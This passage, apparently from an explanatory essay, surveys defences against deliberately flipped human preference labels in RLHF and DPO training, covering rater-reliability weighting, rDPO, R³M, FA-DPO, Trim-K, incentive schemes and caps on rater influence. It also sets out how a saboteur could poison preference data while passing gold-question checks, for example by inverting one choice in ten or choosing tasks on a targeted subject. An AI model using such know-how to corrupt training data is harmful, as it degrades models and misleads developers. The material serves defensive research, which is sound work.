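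Estimating reliability may be even worse for honest raters with unusual tastes than checking agreement is. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 raters prefer blunt answers. A method that judged raters only on pairs of blunt and gentle answers would treat those 20 as inverters and count their votes for blunt answers as votes for gentle ones. This would distort the result more than dismissing them would.

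### Reliability weights on real ratings

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) combined a version of Dawid and Skene's method with DPO. They estimated each rater's error rates on three possible answers (A, B or a tie), inferred the true preference for each pair, and dropped the pairs that came out as ties. They then weighted each remaining pair in training according to how strongly the reliable raters agreed.

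The weights differ fairly little between agreed and disputed pairs. With the scaling constant at 1 and four equally reliable raters, a pair on which all four agree has a weight of 0.88, a pair split three to one has 0.59, and an evenly split pair has 0.50.

They tested this on MultiPref, whose 227 raters averaged about 180 ratings each, and on pairs from HelpSteer2 where raters had disagreed. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on MultiPref. Both benchmarks measure win rates against older versions of GPT-4, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for judges' preference for longer responses.

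| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident ratings | 36.08% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.30% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the reliability estimates. They also raised the share of pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29%, so some of the improvement may come from discarding doubtful pairs rather than from identifying reliable raters. Discarding the ratings that raters had marked as least confident helped less. With a stronger starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the full method lowered DPO's Arena-Hard result on MultiPref from 78.2% to 77.1%.

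The reliability scores are poor evidence against individuals. On MultiPref, most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Some were below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that these mostly belonged to people who had rated too few pairs for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers used each rating's position in the record as a stand-in for a person.

The score is also an average of a rater's accuracy on the three answers (A, B and tie), so it can be the same for random and inverted ratings. Someone who ignores the responses averages one third, as does a perfectly skilled saboteur who swaps A and B but reports ties honestly. The step that infers the true preference uses the separate error rates, so it can reverse the saboteur's votes. The step that sets the training weights uses only the average, so it gives those votes a low weight but doesn't reverse them.

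Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, dealt with a case where nobody rates the same pair twice. ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two responses and asks which is better, but OpenAI can't give those users gold questions. Cai and Li proposed generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response a share μ of the time, then:

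P(user picks the stronger model's response) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

Here η measures attention, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who chooses carefully. If μ is 60%, an attentive user picks the stronger model 60% of the time and a random clicker 50% of the time. The developer can estimate each user's attention by counting how often they pick the stronger model, without reading any prompts, and then train only on the more attentive users' choices. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained models.

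The weak point is μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1) if μ is 60%, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) if μ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate μ from a few tens of comparisons. With 50 comparisons and a true value of 60%, the standard error is 7 points, so the estimate could easily be 53% or 67%.

The range of η has no value for sabotage, but the filter should still catch a rater who reverses every rating. With μ at 60%, that person would pick the stronger model 40% of the time, get an estimate near zero and lose their influence. A vendor could test contractors the same way by mixing in pairs from a strong and a weak model. At the same μ, it would need about 25 such pairs to distinguish a rater who reverses every rating from an honest one, and about 100 to distinguish someone clicking at random from an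 honest rater.

### Losses that allow for false labels

A developer who doesn't know who rated what can change the loss instead. Let ℓ(chosen, rejected) be the ordinary loss, −log σ(gap), for either a reward model or DPO. *Label smoothing* adds a little of the loss for the opposite choice:

(1 − ε)ℓ(chosen, rejected) + εℓ(rejected, chosen)

Here ε is the developer's estimate of the flip rate. The ordinary loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the gap grows, so repeated training can keep widening the gap without limit, even if the label is false. Under label smoothing, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.20 if ε is 0.1, which limits how firmly the model can memorise a flipped comparison.

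However, label smoothing doesn't restore the preference that flipped labels weaken. If 75% of honest raters prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped, the recorded preference for A is 70%. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 then lowers the training target to 66%, which is even further from 75%.

Chowdhury and colleagues corrected this in a method they call rDPO, by subtracting the opposite loss instead of adding it:

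[(1 − ε)ℓ(chosen, rejected) − εℓ(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, suppose the honest choice is A. Write ℓ(A) for the loss if the label says A and ℓ(B) for the loss if it says B. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε, so the average of the numerator is:

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(A) − εℓ(B)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(B) − εℓ(A)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(A)

Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(A), the loss under the honest label. In the example, the correction turns the recorded 70% back into (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80, or 75%.

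The price is a noisier estimate. For a simplified policy that represents each response as a fixed list of d numbers, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that with n comparisons the error in the learned weights is at most of the order of:

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

This bound is 1.7 times as large at a flip rate of 20% as it is with no flips, and five times as large at 40%. For a neural network, the bound includes another term that doesn't shrink as the data grows.

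Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped, and a separate classifier scored the reviews. After 1,000 steps the average score was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. Ordinary DPO on unflipped data also scored 0.99. When they instead trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning, label smoothing improved on the ordinary loss, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.78, and the corrected loss scored 0.94.

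They also trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dialogues without adding any flipped labels. rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, ordinary DPO by 45.8% and label smoothing by 39.2%.

### When the flip rate is wrong or uneven

The film review test gave rDPO an advantage because the researchers had flipped the labels themselves and knew the rate. A developer who buys real comparisons doesn't know the rate, and guessing too high can do more harm than the sabotage. In the earlier example, flipping 5% of the ratings turned a 75% preference into 72.5% and cut the learned gap from 1.10 to 0.97. If the developer sets ε to 0.2, rDPO will adjust the 72.5% to 87.5%, which raises the gap to 1.95.

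Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε on Anthropic's dialogues and chose 0.1, which gave the best results. Held-out comparisons can guide this choice even if they contain flips, provided the flips are evenly spread. The measured accuracy is then ε + (1 − 2ε) times the true accuracy, so the most accurate model still scores highest. But if one saboteur rated a quarter of both the training and the test comparisons on a subject, a model that learns the saboteur's choices will get credit for them on part of the test.

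The correction also fails when flips are concentrated on one topic. In the earlier Bash example, the saboteur's inverted ratings turned a 75% preference into 62.5%, but were only about one in 1,800 of all ratings. Setting ε to the overall rate would leave the Bash preference at 62.5%. Setting it to 0.25 would restore the Bash preference to 75%, but would also turn every honest 75% preference on other subjects into 100%, which corresponds to an infinite gap. The developer would need a separate ε for Bash, and would therefore have to know that Bash had a problem.

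Long training with rDPO can also make the model memorise flipped labels. Compared with ordinary DPO, rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the push from every comparison, and this extra push stays the same size however well the model has learned the label. At an ε of 0.4 it is 2, whereas the ordinary push can't exceed 1. The extra pushes cancel out over many similar comparisons. But if a flipped comparison is unlike anything else in the data, nothing cancels its extra push, and the model can go on memorising it indefinitely.

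### Treating some comparisons as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, avoided a single flip rate by giving each comparison its own correction, δ, in a method called R³M:

P(recorded choice) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

A positive δ explains a surprising choice without changing the scores. To stop the method from explaining everything this way, it charges a penalty of λ times δ, so δ should be zero for most comparisons. At each step the best value is:

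δ = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

Substituting this back shows that R³M caps the push from any one comparison at λ. If the reward model gives the recorded choice a 2% probability, the ordinary push is 0.98, but R³M with λ at 0.3 reduces it to 0.3.

This works well if nearly all honest raters agree and the few surprising choices are mistakes. It works less well for matters of taste, because a minority opinion also produces surprising choices. With λ at 0.3 and many similar pairs, the pushes from the two sides would balance when the reward model had learned a 75% preference among honest raters as 90%, and a 52% preference as 72%.

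Bukharin and colleagues' proof that R³M can recover the true scores also requires the number of false labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. A saboteur who supplies a constant 5% of the ratings breaks this condition, because the number of false labels then grows in proportion to the dataset.

In practice the method still helped with constant flip rates. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots with three kinds of artificial error, and R³M beat the ordinary loss in all but one of 27 settings. The kind of error closest to competent sabotage reversed the clearest pairs. Neither method did well when a quarter of all pairs were reversed this way. With R³M, the three robots earned 16% to 26% of the reward they would have earned if trained with a perfect reward function, compared with 8% to 21% with the ordinary loss.

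They also trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries, without flipping any labels. R³M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on the dialogues and from 57.7% to 62.1% on the summaries, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. Training once, removing doubtful comparisons and training again did slightly better on the summaries (62.6%) but worse on the dialogues (55.1%), and took twice as much computation.

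R³M gave a positive δ to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Claude agreed with the human label less often on these comparisons than on the rest, which suggests that many of their labels were mistakes. But the percentages depend on the developer's choice of λ, so they aren't estimates of how many labels are false.

### Predicting which labels are false

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, kept the idea of a flip rate but let it vary between comparisons. If p is the probability that the model gives the recorded choice, their loss is:

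−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The formula inside the brackets is Crowd-BT's, except that ε varies by comparison instead of by rater. A small second model predicts ε from the responses' lengths, how improbable their text is, and how far apart their scores are. Training alternates between this model and the policy. A comparison has no effect if its predicted ε is 0.5, and above that the policy learns the opposite of the label.

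Xu and colleagues used Pythia-1B to compare this method, FA-DPO, with several others. They flipped labels on purpose and measured win rates against the starting model.

| Method | UltraFeedback: no flips | UltraFeedback: 40% flipped | HH_Golden: no flips | HH_Golden: 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 67.0% | 64.4% | 87.0% | 26.9% |
| Label smoothing | 66.7% | 67.1% | 88.4% | 49.1% |
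| rDPO | 65.6% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | 66.9% | 69.8% | 88.7% | 78.6% |

FA-DPO's impressive result on HH_Golden came from a test that suited it unusually well. Labels were flipped according to a formula based on features of the responses, and FA-DPO used the same type of formula to identify flips, with only the responses' lengths as input. The chosen and rejected responses in HH_Golden also come from visibly different sources, so a model can easily learn which kind should be preferred. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's advantage over label smoothing was less than 3 points.

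A saboteur's flips depend mainly on who the rater was, which a developer can't tell from the lengths of the responses. Adding the rater's identity to the features would bring the method close to Crowd-BT, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that addition.

The method is also circular, because it needs a good policy to recognise false labels and good estimates of which labels are false to train the policy. Xu and colleagues therefore train the flip predictor before the alternation starts. On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, this warm-up raised the policy's accuracy from 77–85% to at least 96.8%.

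### Limiting the worst possible damage

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai also used the mathematics of flips as arrows, described earlier, for defence. In their simplified policy, the strength of a flip depends only on how different the two responses are. A developer can therefore calculate before training which comparisons would do the most harm if flipped, without knowing whether any were.

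The Trim-K method removes the K most dangerous comparisons, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. Both limit how far any set of K flips can move the policy from the one that clean data would have produced. The guarantee fails if there are more than K flips, and if K is too high, the developer loses more good data than necessary.

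Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons, 48,000 of them flipped. They describe this 30% rate as a stress test rather than a realistic estimate. They measured each resulting policy's KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learned from clean data. When the attacker flipped the most dangerous comparisons, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for Trim-K. But K was also 48,000 in that test, so Trim-K removed exactly the comparisons the attacker had flipped.

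A more realistic attacker, who chose flips to steer the policy towards a target, was harder to resist. When Yang and colleagues gave every method a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the divergence was 0.130 for DPO, 0.123 for the softer version and 0.118 for Trim-K. They found that at lower flip rates, the loss of good data and the added penalty could do more harm than the attack.

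Trim-K would do little against an ordinary saboteur, who rates whatever the vendor assigns. If 5% of ratings are inverted and they are no more dangerous than the rest, removing the most dangerous 5% of comparisons leaves about 95% of the inverted ones in the training data.

### Whether laboratories use these methods

It isn't publicly known whether any leading laboratory uses these methods on its contractors' ratings. The papers report only experiments, mostly with public datasets and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some of the researchers worked at large companies, Chowdhury and colleagues at Microsoft Research and one of R³M's creators at Amazon. Chowdhury and colleagues say that practitioners use label smoothing, but they don't name any company.

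Label smoothing would be the easiest to adopt, since it needs only one extra number and no information about raters. For reliability weighting, the vendor would have to label each rater's comparisons with a consistent identifier and pass it on to the buyer, who would need either several ratings per comparison or a reward model good enough to check raters against.

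## Preventing deliberate bad ratings

Correcting for bad ratings loses data and involves guesswork, so a vendor would rather prevent them. Researchers have mostly studied doing this by paying raters more for good work. In their models, raters care only about pay and effort, but a saboteur may want something else.

### Bonuses for passing a check

The simplest scheme is base pay plus a bonus for getting enough gold questions right, or for passing some other check. *How Humans Help LLMs* treats this as a bargain between a company that can't see how carefully a rater works and a rater who weighs money against effort:

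rater's benefit = G(pay) − E(η)

Here η is the share of comparisons, from 0 to 1, that the rater judges carefully. The rater clicks at random on the rest. G is how much the rater values the pay, and E is how much the rater minds the effort. The company sets the pay rule, and the rater then picks the η that suits them best.

An all-or-nothing bonus lets a rater who is well above the pass mark slack off or sabotage some ratings, as long as they stay above it. Suppose a vendor pays $100 to anyone who gets at least 70 of 100 gold questions right. A rater who is normally right 90% of the time could invert one choice in ten, be right 82% of the time, and almost certainly still collect the money. If the vendor paid $1 per correct answer instead, the same sabotage would cost the rater $8 on average.

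The mathematics in *How Humans Help LLMs* also supports pay that rises steadily with the score. With n checks, the company's loss from not seeing the rater's effort shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n under this scheme, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under an all-or-nothing bonus. Going from 25 checks to 100 would therefore cut the loss to about 25% of its earlier size under the first scheme and about 42% under the bonus.

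The checks themselves take a lot of work. On three of the four datasets in the same paper, an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 of a rater's comparisons to judge reliably whether the rater was working carefully, because most of the comparisons were close calls. The paper therefore proposes giving raters some comparisons twice and paying them a bonus for consistency. This would discourage random clicking, but a saboteur who inverts every choice would also get the bonus. The paper's model of rater behavior doesn't cover this case, because the worst rater it allows (η = 0) chooses at random.

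Liu and colleagues tried gold questions with 90 raters on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Raters who got every gold question right were also more accurate on the other comparisons, so good gold questions can identify good raters. But the experiment compared two kinds of gold question, rather than raters with and without a bonus, so we can't tell from it whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

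### Paying raters according to each other's choices

Where there are no known answers, a vendor could use *peer prediction*, which pays people based on how their answers relate to other people's. The obvious version pays raters for agreeing, so a rater who expects to be in the minority earns more by hiding their opinion. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a payment for comparisons that reduces this problem by using a third response.

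For example, Maya, Tom and Ines could each compare two of three responses to the same prompt. Maya compares A with B, Tom compares B with C, and Ines compares A with C. If Maya prefers A to B, this suggests that A is good and B is poor, so she should expect Tom to choose C and Ines to choose A. If Maya chooses A, she therefore receives:

- 2 points if Tom chooses C and Ines chooses A
- −2 points if Tom chooses B and Ines chooses C
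- 0 points otherwise

If she chooses B, the first two payments swap places.

To estimate what an honest report earns, suppose that all six rankings of the three responses are equally likely, and that raters choose the better of two neighbours in the ranking 75% of the time and the best response over the worst 90% of the time. These figures fit the Bradley-Terry formula with gaps of 1.10 and 2.20. When Maya prefers A to B, Tom's chance of choosing C and Ines's chance of choosing A are each 59%. Averaged over the six rankings, an honest report gives Maya a 30% chance of winning 2 points and an 11% chance of losing 2, or 0.37 points on average. An inverted report earns −0.37 points on average, and a coin flip earns zero. The vendor can add 2 points to every payment so that nobody ever owes money, and honest reports will still earn the most on average.

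If a point is worth 25 cents and each task takes 15 minutes, Maya loses about 73 cents an hour by inverting every choice instead of rating honestly. The vendor could make each point worth more, but then luck would also have a larger effect on honest raters' pay.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is Maya's best choice if the other two raters are honest and raters have similar tastes. But if all three invert their choices, each earns exactly what they would have earned by being honest. One saboteur among honest raters can't take advantage of this, though an organised group could.

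The researchers tested the payment on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount on average, compared with about half if their answers had been random. The researchers calculated these payments from existing rankings, so the test doesn't show how people would behave if the money were real. They also picked people of similar age and background, to fit the assumption about tastes. They warn that the payment can encourage lying when opinions are polarised. A rater who prefers blunt answers might earn more by pretending to prefer gentle ones if the other two raters do.

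Raters may be dishonest even if honesty earns them a higher average score. If a vendor dismisses everyone who scores below 50 points, raters will care more about their chance of reaching 50 than about their average. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) looked for schemes in which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any cut-off score. They found that no existing scheme did this without strong assumptions, and proposed one for questions with two possible answers.

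Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, prove the same property for a scheme in which people rank several items and earn more for each pair they order the same way as another randomly chosen participant. The proof allows some people to be less accurate than others, but it assumes that an honest person's ordering of any two items is more likely than not to match another participant's, which may fail when tastes are split. They tested the scheme on simulated rankings and the sushi data, not on ratings of chatbots.

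Peer prediction may not save a vendor much checking, either. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) argues that a buyer who can check some answers directly needs no more checks without peer prediction than with it. One difficulty is that raters can agree on something easier to judge than quality, for example by all picking the longer response without reading either. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) replies that the 2016 proof partly assumes its own conclusion. But it accepts that the criticism could be very strong wherever raters have such an easy signal to agree on, and length is an obvious one for chatbot responses.

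### What a saboteur stands to lose

Chen, Feng and Yu say openly that their model leaves out people who want to distort the results. A simple inequality shows why this matters. Let S be the satisfaction a rater gets from sabotage, measured as the amount of money it would take to make them give it up. Let p be the increase in their chance of losing the job, and L the income they would lose. Sabotage is worth it to them if:

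S > p × L

For a rater who earns $16 an hour for 29 hours a week and expects four more weeks of work, L is $1,856. The vendor might mix 20 gold questions into 200 tasks and dismiss anyone who gets fewer than 14 right. If the rater is normally right 90% of the time, inverting one choice in ten raises the chance of dismissal by about 5 percentage points. The expected loss is about $93, or less than $5 for each of the 20 or so ratings they invert. This would not deter a rater angry enough to give up $5 per rating for revenge.

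The same test works well against laziness. A rater who clicks at random might spend one minute on each task instead of 15. Over 200 tasks, that saves 47 hours, worth about $750 at this wage. But random clicking raises the chance of dismissal by 94 percentage points, for an expected loss of about $1,740. The vendor can do this calculation in advance because it knows what an hour is worth to the rater, but it doesn't know how much the rater values revenge or a clear conscience.

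Guilt can also weaken the threat of dismissal. A rater who thinks the work is wrong may be partly relieved to lose it, so the loss is smaller than the lost income. Stricter monitoring can increase sabotage if raters resent it. In the example, a rater with an S of $80 would not sabotage. If the vendor introduced intrusive checks that raised p from 5% to 6%, the expected loss would rise to $111. But if the checks also angered the rater enough to raise S to $120, sabotage would become worthwhile.

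The developer can also change how it combines ratings so that nobody can benefit from lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that raters may be "strategic, ideologically motivated" or inattentive. It also describes research on *strategyproof* training, which gives up some model quality in return for honest ratings.

If five people want responses of 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 words, the average is 140. The last person can raise it to 180 by claiming to want 380 words, but the median, or middle value, would stay at 140. Using the median therefore protects against people who exaggerate to get the model they would like to use. But a saboteur may want a bad model, and removing the incentive to exaggerate doesn't change that.

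### Better conditions

A vendor could also change both sides of the inequality by treating raters better. If the rater in the example had six months of steady work ahead instead of four weeks, L would be about $12,000, and the same 5-point risk would cost about $600. Steady work would also remove one of the raters' main grievances, which should lower S.

The evidence that better conditions produce better data is modest. Neither Chen and Horton's experiment on pay cuts nor Chandler and Kapelner's experiment on the purpose of work measured sabotage, but the first gives a vendor some reason to explain pay cuts honestly, and the second gives it some reason to avoid suggesting that the work is pointless.

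AWU-CWA and TechEquity claim more broadly that workers' lack of control over their work leads to riskier AI systems. They base this on workers' accounts of short deadlines and inadequate training, not on measurements of the ratings. The claim is plausible for honest mistakes, since nobody can check facts properly without enough time, but it has little bearing on deliberately bad ratings.

Giving raters notice before a project ends, allowing appeals and letting raters refuse tasks are usually defended on grounds of fairness, but each could also affect the data. Notice could reduce deliberate bad ratings, because raters who are surprised by the end of a project have a new grievance. It could also increase them, because raters who know the project is about to end have little to lose. Offering reliable raters a place on the next project would give them a reason to keep working properly until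 the end.

An appeal could show a vendor that it has wrongly blamed a rater. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of bad annotations: annotators who don't follow the instructions, unclear instructions, items that don't contain enough information, matters of opinion, and annotators who are wrong for the job. Retraining or removing someone can help with the first and last. For the others, the vendor needs to change the instructions or the items. A rater who can explain a choice might reveal this before the vendor dismisses several honest people for the same reason.

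If raters had a right to refuse tasks they object to, they could turn them down instead of doing them badly. The Outlier worker who searched only for celebrities' photographs could have passed the assignment to someone else, and the client would have received the data it asked for. But people who refuse tasks on a subject may have different views on it from those who accept, so if many refuse, the ratings could be one-sided.

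### Giving each rater less influence

None of these measures will deter every saboteur, so a vendor may also want to cap each rater's share of the work, both in the whole dataset and in each subject. In the earlier example of four people who rate Bash scripts, a saboteur who always picks the worse script can reverse the reward model's preference on any pair where the honest raters favor the better script less than two thirds of the time. If each rater supplied only 5% of the Bash ratings, that threshold would fall to 52.6%.

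The cap would be expensive, because the vendor would need at least 20 people who know Bash instead of four. With 89 pairs and three ratings for each pair, each person would do about 13 ratings. At 15 minutes per rating, the whole job takes 67 hours, or little more than three hours per person. If each new rater needs five hours of training, the vendor would pay for 100 hours of training instead of 20. Raters with so little work would have almost nothing to lose by sabotaging it, unless the vendor had other work for them. Someone could also get around a cap on accounts by buying a second account.

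Assigning tasks to raters at random costs less, and it prevents saboteurs from choosing which subjects they rate. Contractors on Project Lily pick their tasks from a dashboard, and a saboteur could look for a particular subject if the dashboard shows enough of each task to identify it. If one of 300 equally busy raters spent half their time on a subject that makes up 1% of the tasks, they would supply about 17% of its ratings, compared with 0.3% under random assignment. Random assignment also makes checks on raters fairer, because nobody gets a low agreement rate just from choosing harder prompts.

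Random assignment can coexist with a right to refuse tasks if the vendor limits refusals. A rater who may refuse one task in ten, and uses every refusal to avoid other subjects, can raise a favourite subject's share of their work only from 1% to 1.1%. Specialist work is harder to randomise because the computer can choose only among qualified raters.

### Replacing human comparisons

A developer can avoid hiring raters for some comparisons by having a language model make them. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles, such as a rule against helping with crimes. A language model reads a principle and two responses and picks the one that fits the principle better. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices. Anthropic originally used this method for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

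By 2025, DeepSeek had trained its reasoning model R1 on mathematics and code by checking the answers automatically, though it still used reward models for general requests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that people did worse alone than with language models, particularly on tasks with objective answers. The leading laboratories still value human preference data, according to Lambert.

A language model won't invert its choices because of a pay cut, but it can make the same mistake on every comparison, and collecting more labels from the same model won't correct that mistake. The Skywork team noticed strong biases in different language models when they inspected early labels. Harvey and colleagues interviewed researchers, some of whom said AI annotators made fewer errors than people but that the errors were often harder to explain.

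Automatic checks can replace ratings by people or language models. A program can compare a final answer with a reference answer, run code against tests, or verify each step of a formal proof. Raters can't change whether code passes its tests. But someone has to write the reference answers and tests, and decide exactly what the proof should prove. Contractors already do some of this kind of work. For example, thousands of freelancers have written tasks for OpenAI through Handshake AI.

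A saboteur who writes a wrong reference answer could do more damage than one who inverts a comparison. If the policy tries a problem 16 times in each of three passes through the data, the wrong answer affects 48 rewards. A wrong answer is also easier to catch than an inverted comparison, because a second expert can check it by solving the problem independently.

This protection is weaker for rubrics, which are lists of what a good response should contain. Developers use them where no test exists, for example to score medical advice. If a contractor leaves a warning about side effects off the list, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether it was sabotage, an oversight or a reasonable decision to keep the response short. Reviewers may therefore again have to judge a contractor's taste, and that one person's judgement now affects every response the rubric is used to score.

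Developers also still need human raters when they want to know what people like. Harvey and colleagues point out that an AI's label is the wrong kind of evidence in that case, however consistent it is. Cai and Li suggest that chatbot users could supply some of these judgements instead of contractors. Users know what they wanted from their own prompts, and there are so many of them that each would have very little influence. But users aren't paid, so a company can't deter them from giving deliberately bad ratings by threatening to withhold wages.
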